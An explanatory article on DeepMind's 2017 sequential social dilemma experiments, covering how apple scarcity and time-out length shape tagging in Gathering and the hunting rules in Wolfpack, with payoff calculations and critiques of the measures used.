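# How resource scarcity and other parameters change the game played in Gathering and Wolfpack

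## The two games and the dilemmas they are compared with

Pairs of learning programs gathered apples in a small grid world, where each could use a beam to knock the other out of play. They used the beam more often as apples became scarcer. The kind of social dilemma they faced, and in some cases whether they faced one at all, depended on the game's settings.

Leibo, Zambaldi and three colleagues at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, reported both results in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Their players were reinforcement learners, programs that begin by acting at random and come to favour actions that have brought them reward. The team trained these learners in pairs on two games it had designed, Gathering and Wolfpack. It then repeated the training while varying one or two settings over a range of values, a procedure called a parameter sweep.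 The team described the results using terms from game theory that are much older than either game.

### Greed, fear and three matrix games

In a social dilemma, choices that look sensible to each party can leave all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. In the simplest version, two players each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player can get one of four outcomes, each labeled with a letter.

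| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player defects** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's blog post on the research (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), describes it using prison sentences. If two suspects both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Counting a year as −1 gives R = −1, T = 0, S = −3 and P = −2. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both testify, and each serves a year more than if both had kept silent.

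Plenty of two-by-two games pose no such problem. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even mix of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

The third condition, 2R > T + S, is the least obvious. Suppose R is 3, S is 0 and T is 7. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 a round, more than they would get by always cooperating, so "cooperate" would be the wrong name for the first option. The second condition, R > S, follows from the others. If T > R, then 2R > T + S implies R > S, and if P > S, then R > P implies it too. Code that classifies payoff matrices can include the second condition as a check on the arithmetic, but it never changes the classification.

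The fourth condition contains the two quantities that matter most for the sweeps. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, explicitly restricts both terms to payoff differences, whatever a player thinks or feels. That restriction should also apply here, because the players are small neural networks.

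Leibo and colleagues illustrate the conditions with three standard games. One player's payoffs in each game are listed below, along with the greed and fear calculated from them.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chicken has greed but no fear. Against a cooperator, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, but against a defector, a player gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Stag Hunt has fear but no greed. Against a cooperator, a player gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so the only reason to defect is doubt about the partner, since defecting guarantees at least 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear, so defecting is better whatever the other player does.

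*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas (2026)* sorts games into a table of four cells by whether they have greed, fear, both or neither. It labels the last cell "no dilemma", because cooperating is then the better choice against both a cooperator and a defector. Some of the matrices that Leibo and colleagues derived from trained players fall in this cell.

### From a single choice to a policy

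In a matrix game, cooperating is like pressing a button. Leibo and colleagues object that cooperation outside the textbook takes time, comes in degrees, and has to go ahead on partial information, while each side can see something of what the other is starting to do. So they moved the dilemma into a Markov game. (Game theorists usually say "stochastic game"; Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that matches the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning, treats the two terms as names for a single object.)

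A Markov game has a state, which in a grid world is the current position of everything. At every step both players move at once, and each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state depend only on the current state and the two moves. In the version Leibo and colleagues use, each player sees only part of the state. A policy is a rule that gives a move, or a set of probabilities over moves, for anything the player might see.

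Cooperation is a property of a policy because a single move can't show whether a player is cooperating. In Gathering, a player may step towards the apples to pick one or to line up a shot, and a beam fired down an empty row hurts nobody. It takes many steps to see whether a player keeps trying to remove the other player or leaves it alone. Even then the difference is one of degree, so Leibo and colleagues describe a continuous measure of aggressiveness with two thresholds: policies below the lower one count as cooperating, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

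With the two classes in hand, the four letters carry over. For any pair of policies and any starting state, player *i* has an expected payoff

V_i = E[ r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + … ],

where r_i(t) is that player's reward at step t, and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two cooperating policies played against each other yield R, and two defecting ones yield P. A cooperating policy matched with a defecting one earns S, while its opponent earns T. A sequential social dilemma is then a Markov game together with a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting policies, such that from at least one starting state the resulting payoffs satisfy the four conditions. Leibo and colleagues estimate those payoffs by letting trained policies play each other and averaging the rewards.

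*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition with the same four conditions and extends it to players with unequal prospects by giving each player its own R, P, S and T.

The definition covers the game and the two sets of policies together, so the same grid world can qualify with one choice of policies and fail with another. Garrido-Merchán makes the related point that the dilemma is a property of the payoffs measured between policies, not of any single state of the game. The rules of Gathering alone therefore do not determine whether it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

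### Gathering

In Gathering, two players move around a small map and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and vanishes when a player picks it, and a new one appears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. A longer respawn time, written N_apple, makes apples scarcer.

Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the other player, who is then out of the game for a fixed time-out, N_tagged. Tagging does not directly change either player's reward. Its only benefit is that the remaining player has all the apples to itself during the time-out, but aiming and firing take up steps it could have spent collecting them.

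Defecting in Gathering means often trying to tag the rival, and cooperating means leaving the rival alone. A cooperating player does not have to help anyone and can behave almost as if it were the only player on the map.

Later papers do not all mean the same game by "Gathering". Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a similar-looking apple game in which a single hit tags a player and apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby. Players can overharvest in that game, but not in the original Gathering, where a picked apple returns after a fixed time however many others are gone. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name "Gathering" for the 2017 game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) keeps the original's two-hit rule and fixed regrowth,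 with both respawn time and time-out set to 25 steps, but puts ten players on a large map and has a language model write their policies as code. Results from these games can't be assumed to hold for the two-player sweeps.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, the two learners are wolves hunting a third figure, the prey. Either wolf can capture the prey by touching it. If both wolves are within a diamond-shaped region around the prey at that moment, each receives r_team. Otherwise, the capturing wolf receives r_lone and its partner gets nothing. The experimenters set the region's size through the capture radius. The rationale for the rule is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can fend them off together.

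Leibo and colleagues describe the reward as proportional to the number of wolves in the region. Taken literally, that would fix r_team at twice r_lone. But their sweep varies the group bonus, which is the ratio r_team / r_lone, so the two rewards are best read as separate settings.

In Wolfpack, cooperating means capturing the prey with the partner close by, and defecting means hunting alone. A cooperating wolf must take account of its partner's position, which a lone hunter can ignore. In Gathering, defecting is the more demanding policy, because the defector must track a moving opponent and hit it twice. Leibo and colleagues base much of their case for sequential models on this contrast, since a payoff matrix records how well each policy does but not how hard it was to learn.

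The main text of the 2017 paper does not specify what controls the prey, so anyone who rebuilds the game has to decide. The choice matters because a prey that flees well is harder to capture alone. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning (2020)*, which studies teamwork among changing partners, also trains the prey, penalizing them each time the wolves catch them. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork (2022)* requires at least two hunters next to the prey for a capture, which removes the temptation to hunt alone that made the original a possible dilemma.

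### The learners

Both games use the same kind of player, a deep Q-network. This is a neural network that takes in the player's current view and puts out one number per available action, an estimate of the discounted reward to expect after taking it. The player normally picks the action with the highest number. Learning consists of correcting the estimates. When a player in situation s takes action a, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, the update is

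Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α here is the size of the correction. The old estimate thus moves part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each player stores its recent experience and draws random samples from the store to make these corrections. The defaults were as follows.

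| Setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| View | 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side, in colour |
| Actions | 8: four steps, two turns, fire the beam, stand still |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps |
| Network | two hidden layers of 32 units each |
| Discount γ | 0.99 per step |
| Random exploration | falls steadily from 100% to 10% of moves |
| Stored experience | 100,000 transitions |

For the Gathering sweep, training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes if one counts steps of the game.

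With a discount of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so a player can learn from benefits that arrive well after the action that caused them, such as the benefit of tagging. Exploration sets a minimum rate of beam use during training. At the final setting, a tenth of all moves are random and one in eight of those is the beam, so even a player whose network never favours the beam fires it about once in 80 moves.

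The policies also have no memory. They choose each move from the current view alone, so a player that has just returned from a time-out cannot act on that fact unless something on the screen reveals it. Such a player mostly cannot use strategies like tit-for-tat, which respond in kind to the other player's last choice and dominate the literature on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Finally, the two learners are independent. Each has its own network and treats the other as part of the environment, without modeling the other's goals or how it learns. Garrido-Merchán notes that this treatment is exact only when the other player's policy stays fixed, and here both policies change throughout training. Leibo and colleagues openly accept this and class the independence assumption as a form of bounded rationality. They study which social effects appear when each player follows a particular learning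 rule.

They also describe using deep Q-networks to find equilibria, which claims more than the method can guarantee. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain by switching policy alone. Garrido-Merchán lists among the field's negative results that learners that adapt without regard to each other's payoffs are not guaranteed, in general, to reach one. The policies in the sweeps are best read as the ones this learner reached in each setting with these defaults. A different learner might reach different policies under the same rules.

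## Varying apple regrowth and time-outs in Gathering

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied the respawn time of the apples and the length of the time-out, but kept the learners the same. They wanted to test whether conflict would emerge from learning when apples were scarce.

### The grid, the training and the count

The experimenter trains a new pair of players for 40 million steps under each combination of apple respawn time and time-out length, then measures how often the trained players fire the beam. Because each pair learns under only one combination, players trained where apples are scarce have never played where they are plentiful.

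Leibo and colleagues show the respawn times and time-outs they tested, and the rates they measured, only in plots. One plot covers the two settings together, and a set of line graphs shows beam use for different kinds of learner. Any number read from these plots should be quoted as approximate. In the text, they say only which conditions had more beam use and which had less.

The measure behind the plots is

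beam-use rate = beam actions in the measurement period / steps with both players in play.

The aggressiveness measure divides a player's shots by only the steps when its rival is in play, because the player has nobody to shoot at during the rival's time-out. Dividing by the whole episode would make the players that tagged most effectively look less aggressive than they were. For example, if a player fires 20 shots in a 1,000-step episode and its rival is out for 800 of those steps, the rate is 0.1 shots per step over the 200 steps with a target, but only 0.02 over the whole episode.

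### What the players learned

The main result of the sweep is that players trained with scarce apples or long time-outs fired often, and did so more than players trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs. The names of the two settings make it easy to mistake this result for its opposite.

| Setting | Name in the 2017 paper | Effect of a larger value | Beam use |
|---|---|---|---|
| N_apple | abundance | apples take longer to return | higher |
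| N_tagged | conflict-cost | a tagged player stays out longer | higher |

A larger value of N_apple, the "abundance" parameter, means fewer apples. Leibo and colleagues describe N_apple as abundance in one figure caption and as scarcity in another. This matters to anyone who reuses the design, because the later payoff analysis takes its cooperators from the "high abundance" settings, which have small N_apple.

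The term "conflict-cost" is worse, because it suggests a deterrent, whereas beam use rose with longer time-outs. A long time-out hurts the tagged player and benefits the one who tagged it. Raising N_tagged doesn't change the effort the attacker spends aiming and firing. An aggressive player does risk a long time-out if its rival shoots back, but holding fire wouldn't protect it from being tagged.

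The sweep therefore doesn't test whether penalizing aggression more heavily reduces it, because such a test would have to penalize the shooter. Cleanup, a public-goods game that Gallego runs alongside Gathering, has a beam that does this. Each use subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Varying the shooter's penalty would be a sweep of conflict cost in the ordinary sense.

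Leibo and colleagues also describe the pattern in two ways that don't quite match. In the body of the paper, they associate high aggression with scarce apples *or* long time-outs. In the caption to the main plot, they write that aggressive policies arise where the two *combine*. These descriptions differ for mixed cases, such as plentiful apples with long time-outs.

According to a remark elsewhere in the paper, even the learners that give most weight to future rewards do not learn to attack when apples are very abundant, because the apples return faster than a single player can collect them. Removing a rival then gains a player nothing, however long the rival is absent. A long time-out alone should therefore not be enough to produce attacks at that extreme, and "combine" must be the better word there. For the range in between, we can tell which word fits only from the plotted rates.

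The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the beam-use rate changed with further learning, it almost always rose. A short pilot run should therefore show which settings will produce more firing, though it will probably understate how much.

In DeepMind's blog post on the research, Leibo and colleagues describe the result more simply, as what happens when "the number of apples is reduced". The experimenters actually changed how long a picked apple takes to grow back. The number of apples on the map also depends on how fast the players pick them.

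### What the beam-use rate leaves out

The beam-use rate is a reasonable proxy for attempts to tag the rival, but it measures harm poorly because it also counts shots that miss.

How often a player fires its beam depends on its skill as well as on how often it tags rivals. Tagging takes two hits, so a player that never misses needs two beam actions per tag, while one that hits one time in five needs about ten. If both tag their rivals equally often, the less accurate player looks five times as aggressive when aggression is measured by beam use. A player whose aim improves during training could tag more while firing less. A rival that dodges well also takes more shots to tag.

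Some shots may not be aimed at a player. A frame from Gathering that Leibo and colleagues print shows one player directing its beam at the spot where apples reappear while the other approaches from the south. The shot could be an ambush, a way of guarding the spot, or a wasted step, and the rate counts all three the same way.

Scarcity may also raise the firing count without any hostility. When there is no ripe apple to walk to, a player loses almost nothing by firing, and its value estimates for the eight actions may be nearly equal. Some of the extra firing on poor maps could therefore be idle. Control runs with a beam that has no effect, or with a player alone on the map at each respawn time, would show how much. The 2017 paper mentions neither control.

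Lengthening the time-out while keeping the respawn time fixed changes nothing for a pair of agents whose shots never land. If beam use rises as the time-out lengthens, idle firing can't explain the increase, and tagging must be part of the reason.

Random moves complicate the picture in a different way. The 10% of moves still random at the end of training add one chance shot in every 80 moves, or 0.0125 per step. If g is the share of a player's deliberate moves that are beam actions, then a rate measured with exploration still on is

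rate = 0.0125 + 0.9 · g.

If exploration was on during measurement, a measured rate of 0.05 would mean that about 4% of deliberate moves were shots. With exploration off, it would mean 5%. Leibo and colleagues do not state whether it was on. This hardly matters for comparing settings, since exploration adds the same amount to every cell of the grid and shrinks the differences between cells by only a tenth. It matters a good deal for judging whether a particular player was peaceful, because with exploration on, even a player that never deliberately chose the beam would score 0.0125.

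Leibo and colleagues report that changes in the beam rate over training were almost always increases. This fits better with rates measured with exploration off, or only after it had fallen, though their wording is too brief to be sure. Every move is random at the start of training, so chance alone gives 1/8 = 0.125 shots per step, ten times the final floor. If the rates had been measured with exploration on throughout, a learner that never came to value the beam would show a steep fall.

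It is also unclear whether the beam-use rate includes shots fired while the rival was out. The rate is described as the number of beam actions "during a time horizon" divided by the time both players were in play. If those shots were counted and exploration was on, a player whose rival was out for 800 of 1,000 steps would fire about 10 random shots in those 800 steps. Dividing them by the other 200 steps would add 0.05 to the player's rate, four times the ordinary chance level. This addition grows as time-outs lengthen, so it would produce part of the reported effect even if the players' behavior didn't change. Code that re-runs the sweep should exclude those shots from the count.

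A better record would include the effects of the shots. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the 2017 paper on a related apple game, uses a measure called peace, the average number of players not in a time-out. If two players each spend 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode out of play, peace is (2,000 − 200) / 1,000 = 1.8, against a maximum of 2. Peace captures harm, but the same number of tags lowers it twice as much when each time-out is twice as long, which is a problem in a sweep over time-outs. Counting completed tags avoids this. A sweep that logged shots, tags, steps out of play and apples collected would let a reader see whether scarcity made players hostile, made them less accurate, or left them with nothing else to do.

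### Repeated runs and re-runs

Leibo and colleagues do not state how many pairs they trained at each setting, and their text mentions no error bars or confidence intervals. Two learners that adapt to each other can settle on different behaviors from different random starts, so results from a single pair per setting could be misleading. On one map of the related apple game, for example, the player that happened to learn first how to keep others out of its territory stayed ahead for the rest of training.

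Later work in the same line is more explicit about its training runs. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained players on four games, including an apple-harvesting game with a tagging beam. For that game they launched ten independent training runs at each setting and plotted 95% confidence intervals. They also matched the maps across conditions, so that the first run at each population size trained on the same maps. A scarcity sweep could do the same by giving run 1 the same random seed and starting positions at every respawn-time setting.

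The missing run count weakens the 2017 evidence but doesn't invalidate it. A trend across a whole grid is less likely to arise by chance than a difference between two cells, because neighbouring settings act as rough repeats of each other. Beam use also rises with scarcity for both network sizes in the blog post's graph, so the trend appeared in separately trained players. The text can't support a claim about the size of the effect or about any single cell.

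The same team ran all of those repeats with the same software. A brief search found no independent re-run of the scarcity sweep, though one may exist.

Several later papers could be mistaken for repeats of the sweep. Gallego's version of Gathering has a single respawn time and a single time-out, so it doesn't compare scarce apples with plentiful ones. It does show that the effect of a respawn time on scarcity depends on the number of apple sites and players. With about 120 sites and a respawn time of 25 steps, the map can yield at most 120 / 25 = 4.8 apples per step, or roughly half an apple per step for each of its ten players. With 10 sites and two players, the same respawn time would yield at most a fifth of an apple per step for each player. Leibo and colleagues show their map in a picture but don't give the number of sites in the text. Anyone who repeats the sweep should report the supply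 per player as well as N_apple.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* uses the related apple game under the name "Gathering", so it isn't a re-run either. It does report a bug worth checking for. In the version its team started from, two players could put each other into time-out on the same step. The team treated this as an error and removed it. The bug would matter more in a two-player game, where a double tag leaves no one on the map to collect apples.

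### When apples grow from other apples

Perolat and colleagues' commons game, a related apple game, replaces Gathering's fixed respawn time with random regrowth. At each step, the probability that an empty site regrows an apple depends on how many apples are within a radius of two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
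| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The average waits are one divided by the regrowth probability, assuming the neighbourhood stays the same. When a patch is thinned from five apples to two, each empty site takes ten times as long to refill on average. Picking the last apple leaves the patch empty until the episode ends and the map resets.

Learning in this game went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the players wandered, picked the apples they came across, and soon stopped using the beam because it brought them no benefit. As they got better at finding apples, they began to strip the map of them. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random, and no apples were left after about 500 steps.

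The harvest recovered from around episode 1,500 because of the beam. Some players learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival kept it from taking apples they could have for themselves. Tagging then spread to situations with more and more apples. Peace fell steadily, while the total harvest climbed back to slightly above its starting level.

The order of events in the commons game differs from that in Gathering, where differences in beam use appeared early and mostly stayed. This is likely because the experimenters impose scarcity from the first step in Gathering, while players in the commons game create it themselves once they are skilled enough to empty the map. Both games link scarcity to tagging, but continued training in the commons game led players to tag in richer conditions too. The level of scarcity at which players "become aggressive" may therefore depend on how long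 they train.

To check that tagging was protecting the apples, Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled. Sustainability, which they define as the average time step at which players collect their rewards, ended considerably lower. In a 1,000-step episode, players who pick at a steady rate score about 500 if the apples last to the end and about 250 if they run out halfway. The lower score meant that players often used up the apples before the episode was over.

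So tagging can waste apples in Gathering and save them in the other game, because an unpicked apple has a different effect in each. In Gathering, a site can't produce another apple until someone picks the one already there. If one player is in time-out and its rival can't cover the whole map, some ripe apples stay unpicked and their sites stop producing. If the rival can cover the map, tagging mostly moves apples from one player to the other, minus any the shooter loses by aiming, so the pair gains nothing in either case.

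In the commons game, unpicked apples help nearby apples regrow, so time-outs speed up regrowth by leaving more apples unpicked. If each of twelve players spends a quarter of its time in time-out, only nine are harvesting on average. Tagging therefore acts as a crude limit on the number of harvesters, though no player intends this and each learns to tag because it gets more apples that way.

Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tag with policies that don't, in groups with different mixes of the two. Late in training, a player did better by tagging whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to tag. This was more tagging than was best for the group, since the average harvest per player was highest when seven players did not tag.

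When only one of twelve players had a beam, that player drove the others out of a small territory. Keeping them away protected the apple stock there, and the player harvested it sustainably and collected more than they did. The others generally exhausted the rest of the map.

The two games differ in more than regrowth. In the commons game, one hit tags a player, the beam is five squares wide, and the groups are larger, all of which make tagging easier or crowding worse. The no-beam comparison is a fair test of what the beam does within the commons game, but it doesn't show that the regrowth rule alone reverses the effect. The cleanest test would keep the two-player Gathering map, its two-hit rule and its learners, change only the regrowth rule to the one in the table above, and run both versions with and without the beam.

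Tagging also may not rescue the commons every time. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) rebuilt the commons game from open-source code to study whether players that share opinions of each other cooperate more, using ten players and ten independent runs. The baseline players had the beam but no reputations. Their sustainability score fell from about 480 to 260, and their average harvest peaked near 67 apples early on, then fell to around 50. Wu reports no recovery like the one in 2017. The rebuilt game differs from the original in several settings, including how far players can see, so this result doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it does suggest that the recovery depends on details that neither team has isolated.

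With reputations switched on, Wu's players harvested more than 110 apples each, more sustainably and with less time in time-outs. In the 2017 commons game, the harvest had recovered only as players spent more time in time-outs. Wu's players avoided this trade-off because their rewards included their standing with the others, and a player gained standing by leaving one of the last two apples in view unpicked. This restraint limited the harvest, as time-outs had, without taking anyone out of play.

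## When tagging pays: a worked calculation

Removing a rival stops being useful only when the map produces apples at least as fast as both players together can pick them. Leibo and colleagues attribute the lack of attacks on very rich maps to apples returning faster than one player can collect them, which is nearly right but too weak a condition. Suppose one player can pick an apple every two steps and the map produces two apples every three steps. One player alone can't keep up, yet two players sharing the map get only one apple every three steps each, so each would still collect more if the other disappeared.

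A simple model, which is not from the 2017 paper, extends this arithmetic to the whole payoff matrix. Its numbers are invented for illustration because the paper's text doesn't give the number of apple sites or how fast players pick and aim. The method has a precedent in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), which calculates R, P, T and S by hand as expected reward per step in a coin-collecting game.

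### What one tag is worth

Suppose the map has M apple sites. If players pick every apple as soon as it appears, the supply is F = M / N_apple apples per step. One player can pick at most c apples per step. Tagging the rival takes k steps of aiming and firing, during which the attacker picks nothing. The rival is then out for L = N_tagged steps.

A player alone on the map picks a = min(c, F) apples per step. Two players who leave each other alone pick b = min(c, F/2) each. So

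gain from one tag = L(a − b) − kb.

The first term is the extra harvest during the time-out, and the second is the harvest the attacker misses while aiming. The attacker loses nothing else, because Gathering doesn't penalize shots. McKee and colleagues likewise say that the tagging beam in their own apple game carries no direct penalty, only opportunity costs.

With M = 10, c = 0.5, k = 8 and L = 25, a respawn time of 10 supplies one apple per step, exactly what two players can pick. Then a and b are both 0.5, and the attacker loses 4 apples by tagging and gains nothing. With a respawn time of 15, b drops to 0.33 while a stays at 0.5, and the attacker's net gain is 25 × 0.167 − 8 × 0.333 = 1.5 apples. Tagging breaks even at a respawn time of about 13.2.

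### From one tag to four payoffs

If a defecting player tags its rival again every time the rival returns, each cycle lasts L + k steps. The four payoffs, in apples per step, are as follows.

- R = b. Both players pick in peace.
- T = La / (L + k). The attacker picks nothing for k steps, then has the map to itself for L.
- S = ka / (L + k). The victim has the map to itself while the attacker aims, then is out.
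- P = La / (2(L + k)). Both players aim at each other, and each wins half the duels.

The formula for P resembles one in older work on animals that steal food. In Broom and Ruxton's model, which *Models of kleptoparasitism on networks* extends, a fight takes time and both animals are equally likely to win. Leibo and colleagues describe mutual defection in Gathering as the players taking turns tagging each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A player who wins half the duels gets the same amount of time alone on average.

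| Respawn time | Time-out | R | T | P | S | Gain from one tag | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.500 | 0.379 | 0.189 | 0.121 | −4.0 | Stag Hunt |
| 15 | 25 | 0.333 | 0.379 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 1.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 20 | 25 | 0.250 | 0.379 | 0.189 | 0.121 | 4.3 | none (2R = T + S) |
| 40 | 25 | 0.125 | 0.189 | 0.095 | 0.061 | 2.1 | none (2R = T + S) |
| 19 | 10 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.3 | Chicken |

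As the respawn time rises from 10 to 15, the growing scarcity lowers R, the payoff for mutual peace, but doesn't change T, P or S. Those three depend on how much a lone player can pick, and a lone player picks at full speed until the supply falls below c.

### Two thresholds

Greed, T > R, turns out to be the same condition as a positive gain from one tag. It begins where

N_apple = M(L + k) / (2cL),

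which gives 10 × 33 / 25 = 13.2. On the abundant side of that point, making apples somewhat scarcer has no effect on whether attacking a peaceful rival pays.

The second threshold is N_apple = M/c, here 20, where one player becomes able to pick everything the map produces. When a defector meets a cooperator, exactly one of them is picking at any moment, so T + S always equals a. Two cooperators together collect 2b. Past a respawn time of 20, both sums equal the whole supply, so 2R = T + S and the third condition for a social dilemma, 2R > T + S, fails. At 40, the order T > R > P > S still holds, and anyone who checked only that order would report a Prisoner's Dilemma. But two cooperators no longer collect more apples in total than a defector and a cooperator do, so tagging a peaceful rival only changes who gets the apples.

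This also happens outside the toy model. Altmann and colleagues measured the payoffs in a two-player version of Harvest, an apple game with regrowth, and found R ≈ 0.3, P ≈ 0.06, T ≈ 0.9 and S ≈ −0.01. They call it a Prisoner's Dilemma because T > R > P > S. However, 2R is about 0.6 and T + S is about 0.89, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do better than two who cooperated. The matrix therefore fails the 2017 paper's third condition, 2R > T + S, and isn't a social dilemma by that paper's definition. Altmann and colleagues state this condition as an extra requirement for the repeated game, but they don't apply it to these figures.

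*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a dilemma differently, and the scarce settings fail that definition too. It requires the players' total reward to rise whenever one player switches to cooperating, whatever the others do. In the model, when the respawn time is above 20, switching to cooperation against a cooperator leaves the total unchanged.

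Willis and colleagues also measure how severe a dilemma is. They let players exchange a fixed share of their rewards and find the largest share each can keep while cooperation remains the better choice. With two players, this share lies between 0.5 and 1, and a lower value means a harder dilemma. For the model with a time-out of 25, the share is about 0.74 up to a respawn time of about 16, then falls to 0.5 at 20. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore hardest to resolve just before it stops counting as a dilemma.

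Both thresholds scale with the number of apple sites, so the same respawn time can give different types of game. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) uses Gathering with apples that return after 40 frames and treats it as a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. With 10 sites, the model gives a tie at that respawn time. With 25 sites and the other numbers unchanged, greed begins at 33 frames and the second threshold is at 50, so 40 frames gives a Prisoner's Dilemma.

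### Time-outs and fear

The fear condition, P > S, reduces to L > 2k. The supply of apples doesn't affect this condition, because P and S are both fractions of what a lone player picks. A player under attack can go on picking until it is hit, or fight back and win half the time. Fighting back is better if half a time-out (L/2) is longer than the time it takes to aim (k).

Together, the conditions for greed and fear divide the settings as follows, still with M = 10, c = 0.5 and k = 8.

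| Time-out | Before greed begins | From there to a respawn time of 20 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | no dilemma | (greed never begins) | no dilemma |
| 9 to 16 | no dilemma | Chicken | 2R = T + S |
| 17 or more | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | 2R = T + S |

The game is Chicken for only a small range of these parameters. With a time-out of 10, the respawn time must be between 18 and 20, and even with a time-out of 16, the range widens only to between 15 and 20.

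The Stag Hunt cell is more surprising because it includes the most abundant maps, where Leibo and colleagues see no motive to defect. A player has no motive to attack a peaceful rival, but tagging a rival that keeps attacking removes a threat, so shooting back is better than picking apples until hit. Mutual peace and mutual tagging are therefore both stable. On a map with more apples than two players can pick, cooperating is the better choice if the rival is peaceful with a probability above 1 − 2k/L, which is 0.36 for a time-out of 25 and 0.84 for a time-out of 100.

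This bears on the mixed case of plentiful apples and long time-outs, where the 2017 paper's two descriptions of its result disagree. Long time-outs can't create greed there, but they make peace fragile, because if both learners happen to get into the habit of shooting early in training, neither gains by stopping alone.

Fear can also differ between the two players. *Models of kleptoparasitism on networks* lets the attacker's chance of winning a fight take any value between 0 and 1. If a Gathering player wins a share w of its duels, fighting back is worthwhile only when w > k/L, which is 0.32 with a time-out of 25. A player that wins a much smaller share should keep picking apples even while under attack.

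### Very scarce apples

The gain from a tag peaks at 4.25 apples, when the respawn time is 20. It halves by a respawn time of 40 and again by 80. The ratio of T to R stays at about 1.5 throughout, so tagging remains the better choice against a peaceful rival.

Ecologists have a related account of when animals defend food. Oldfield, Harris and Hofmann (2015), in *Integrating resource defence theory with a neural nonapeptide pathway*, describe two thresholds of resource density. Below the lower one, there is too little food to justify the effort of driving competitors away, and above the upper one, there is enough for everyone, so defence gains nothing. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* also concludes from earlier work that defence should usually peak at intermediate abundance. Fruit flies showed this pattern in *How Food Controls Aggression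 in Drosophila*, where fighting between pairs of males increased as the food patch grew to 707 square millimetres, then gradually declined as it grew to 2,376.

The model reproduces the ecologists' upper threshold but not their lower one. An animal that fights spends energy and risks injury however little food there is, whereas a Gathering player loses only the apples it could have picked, and that loss shrinks as apples become scarcer. Adding a fixed penalty for firing restores the lower threshold. If each shot lost the player one apple, as in Cleanup, and a tag took exactly two shots, tagging a peaceful rival would be worthwhile only for respawn times between about 15.7 and 42.5. The original game has no such penalty, so a fall in tagging at extreme scarcity would need another explanation, perhaps that the learner fails to detect so small a gain.

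### What the model leaves out

The calculation's most serious omission is that apples accumulate. The formula for P counts everything that ripens during a duel as lost, but in Gathering a ripe apple stays on the map until someone picks it. At a respawn time of 40, about two apples ripen during an eight-step duel, and the winner has plenty of time to collect them as well as the new ones. P then rises from 0.095 to almost R, which is 0.125. Fighting wastes hardly any apples when they are this scarce, so the game becomes close to a pure contest over a fixed harvest. This strengthens the case against calling very scarce settings a Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation also barely beats mutual defection there.

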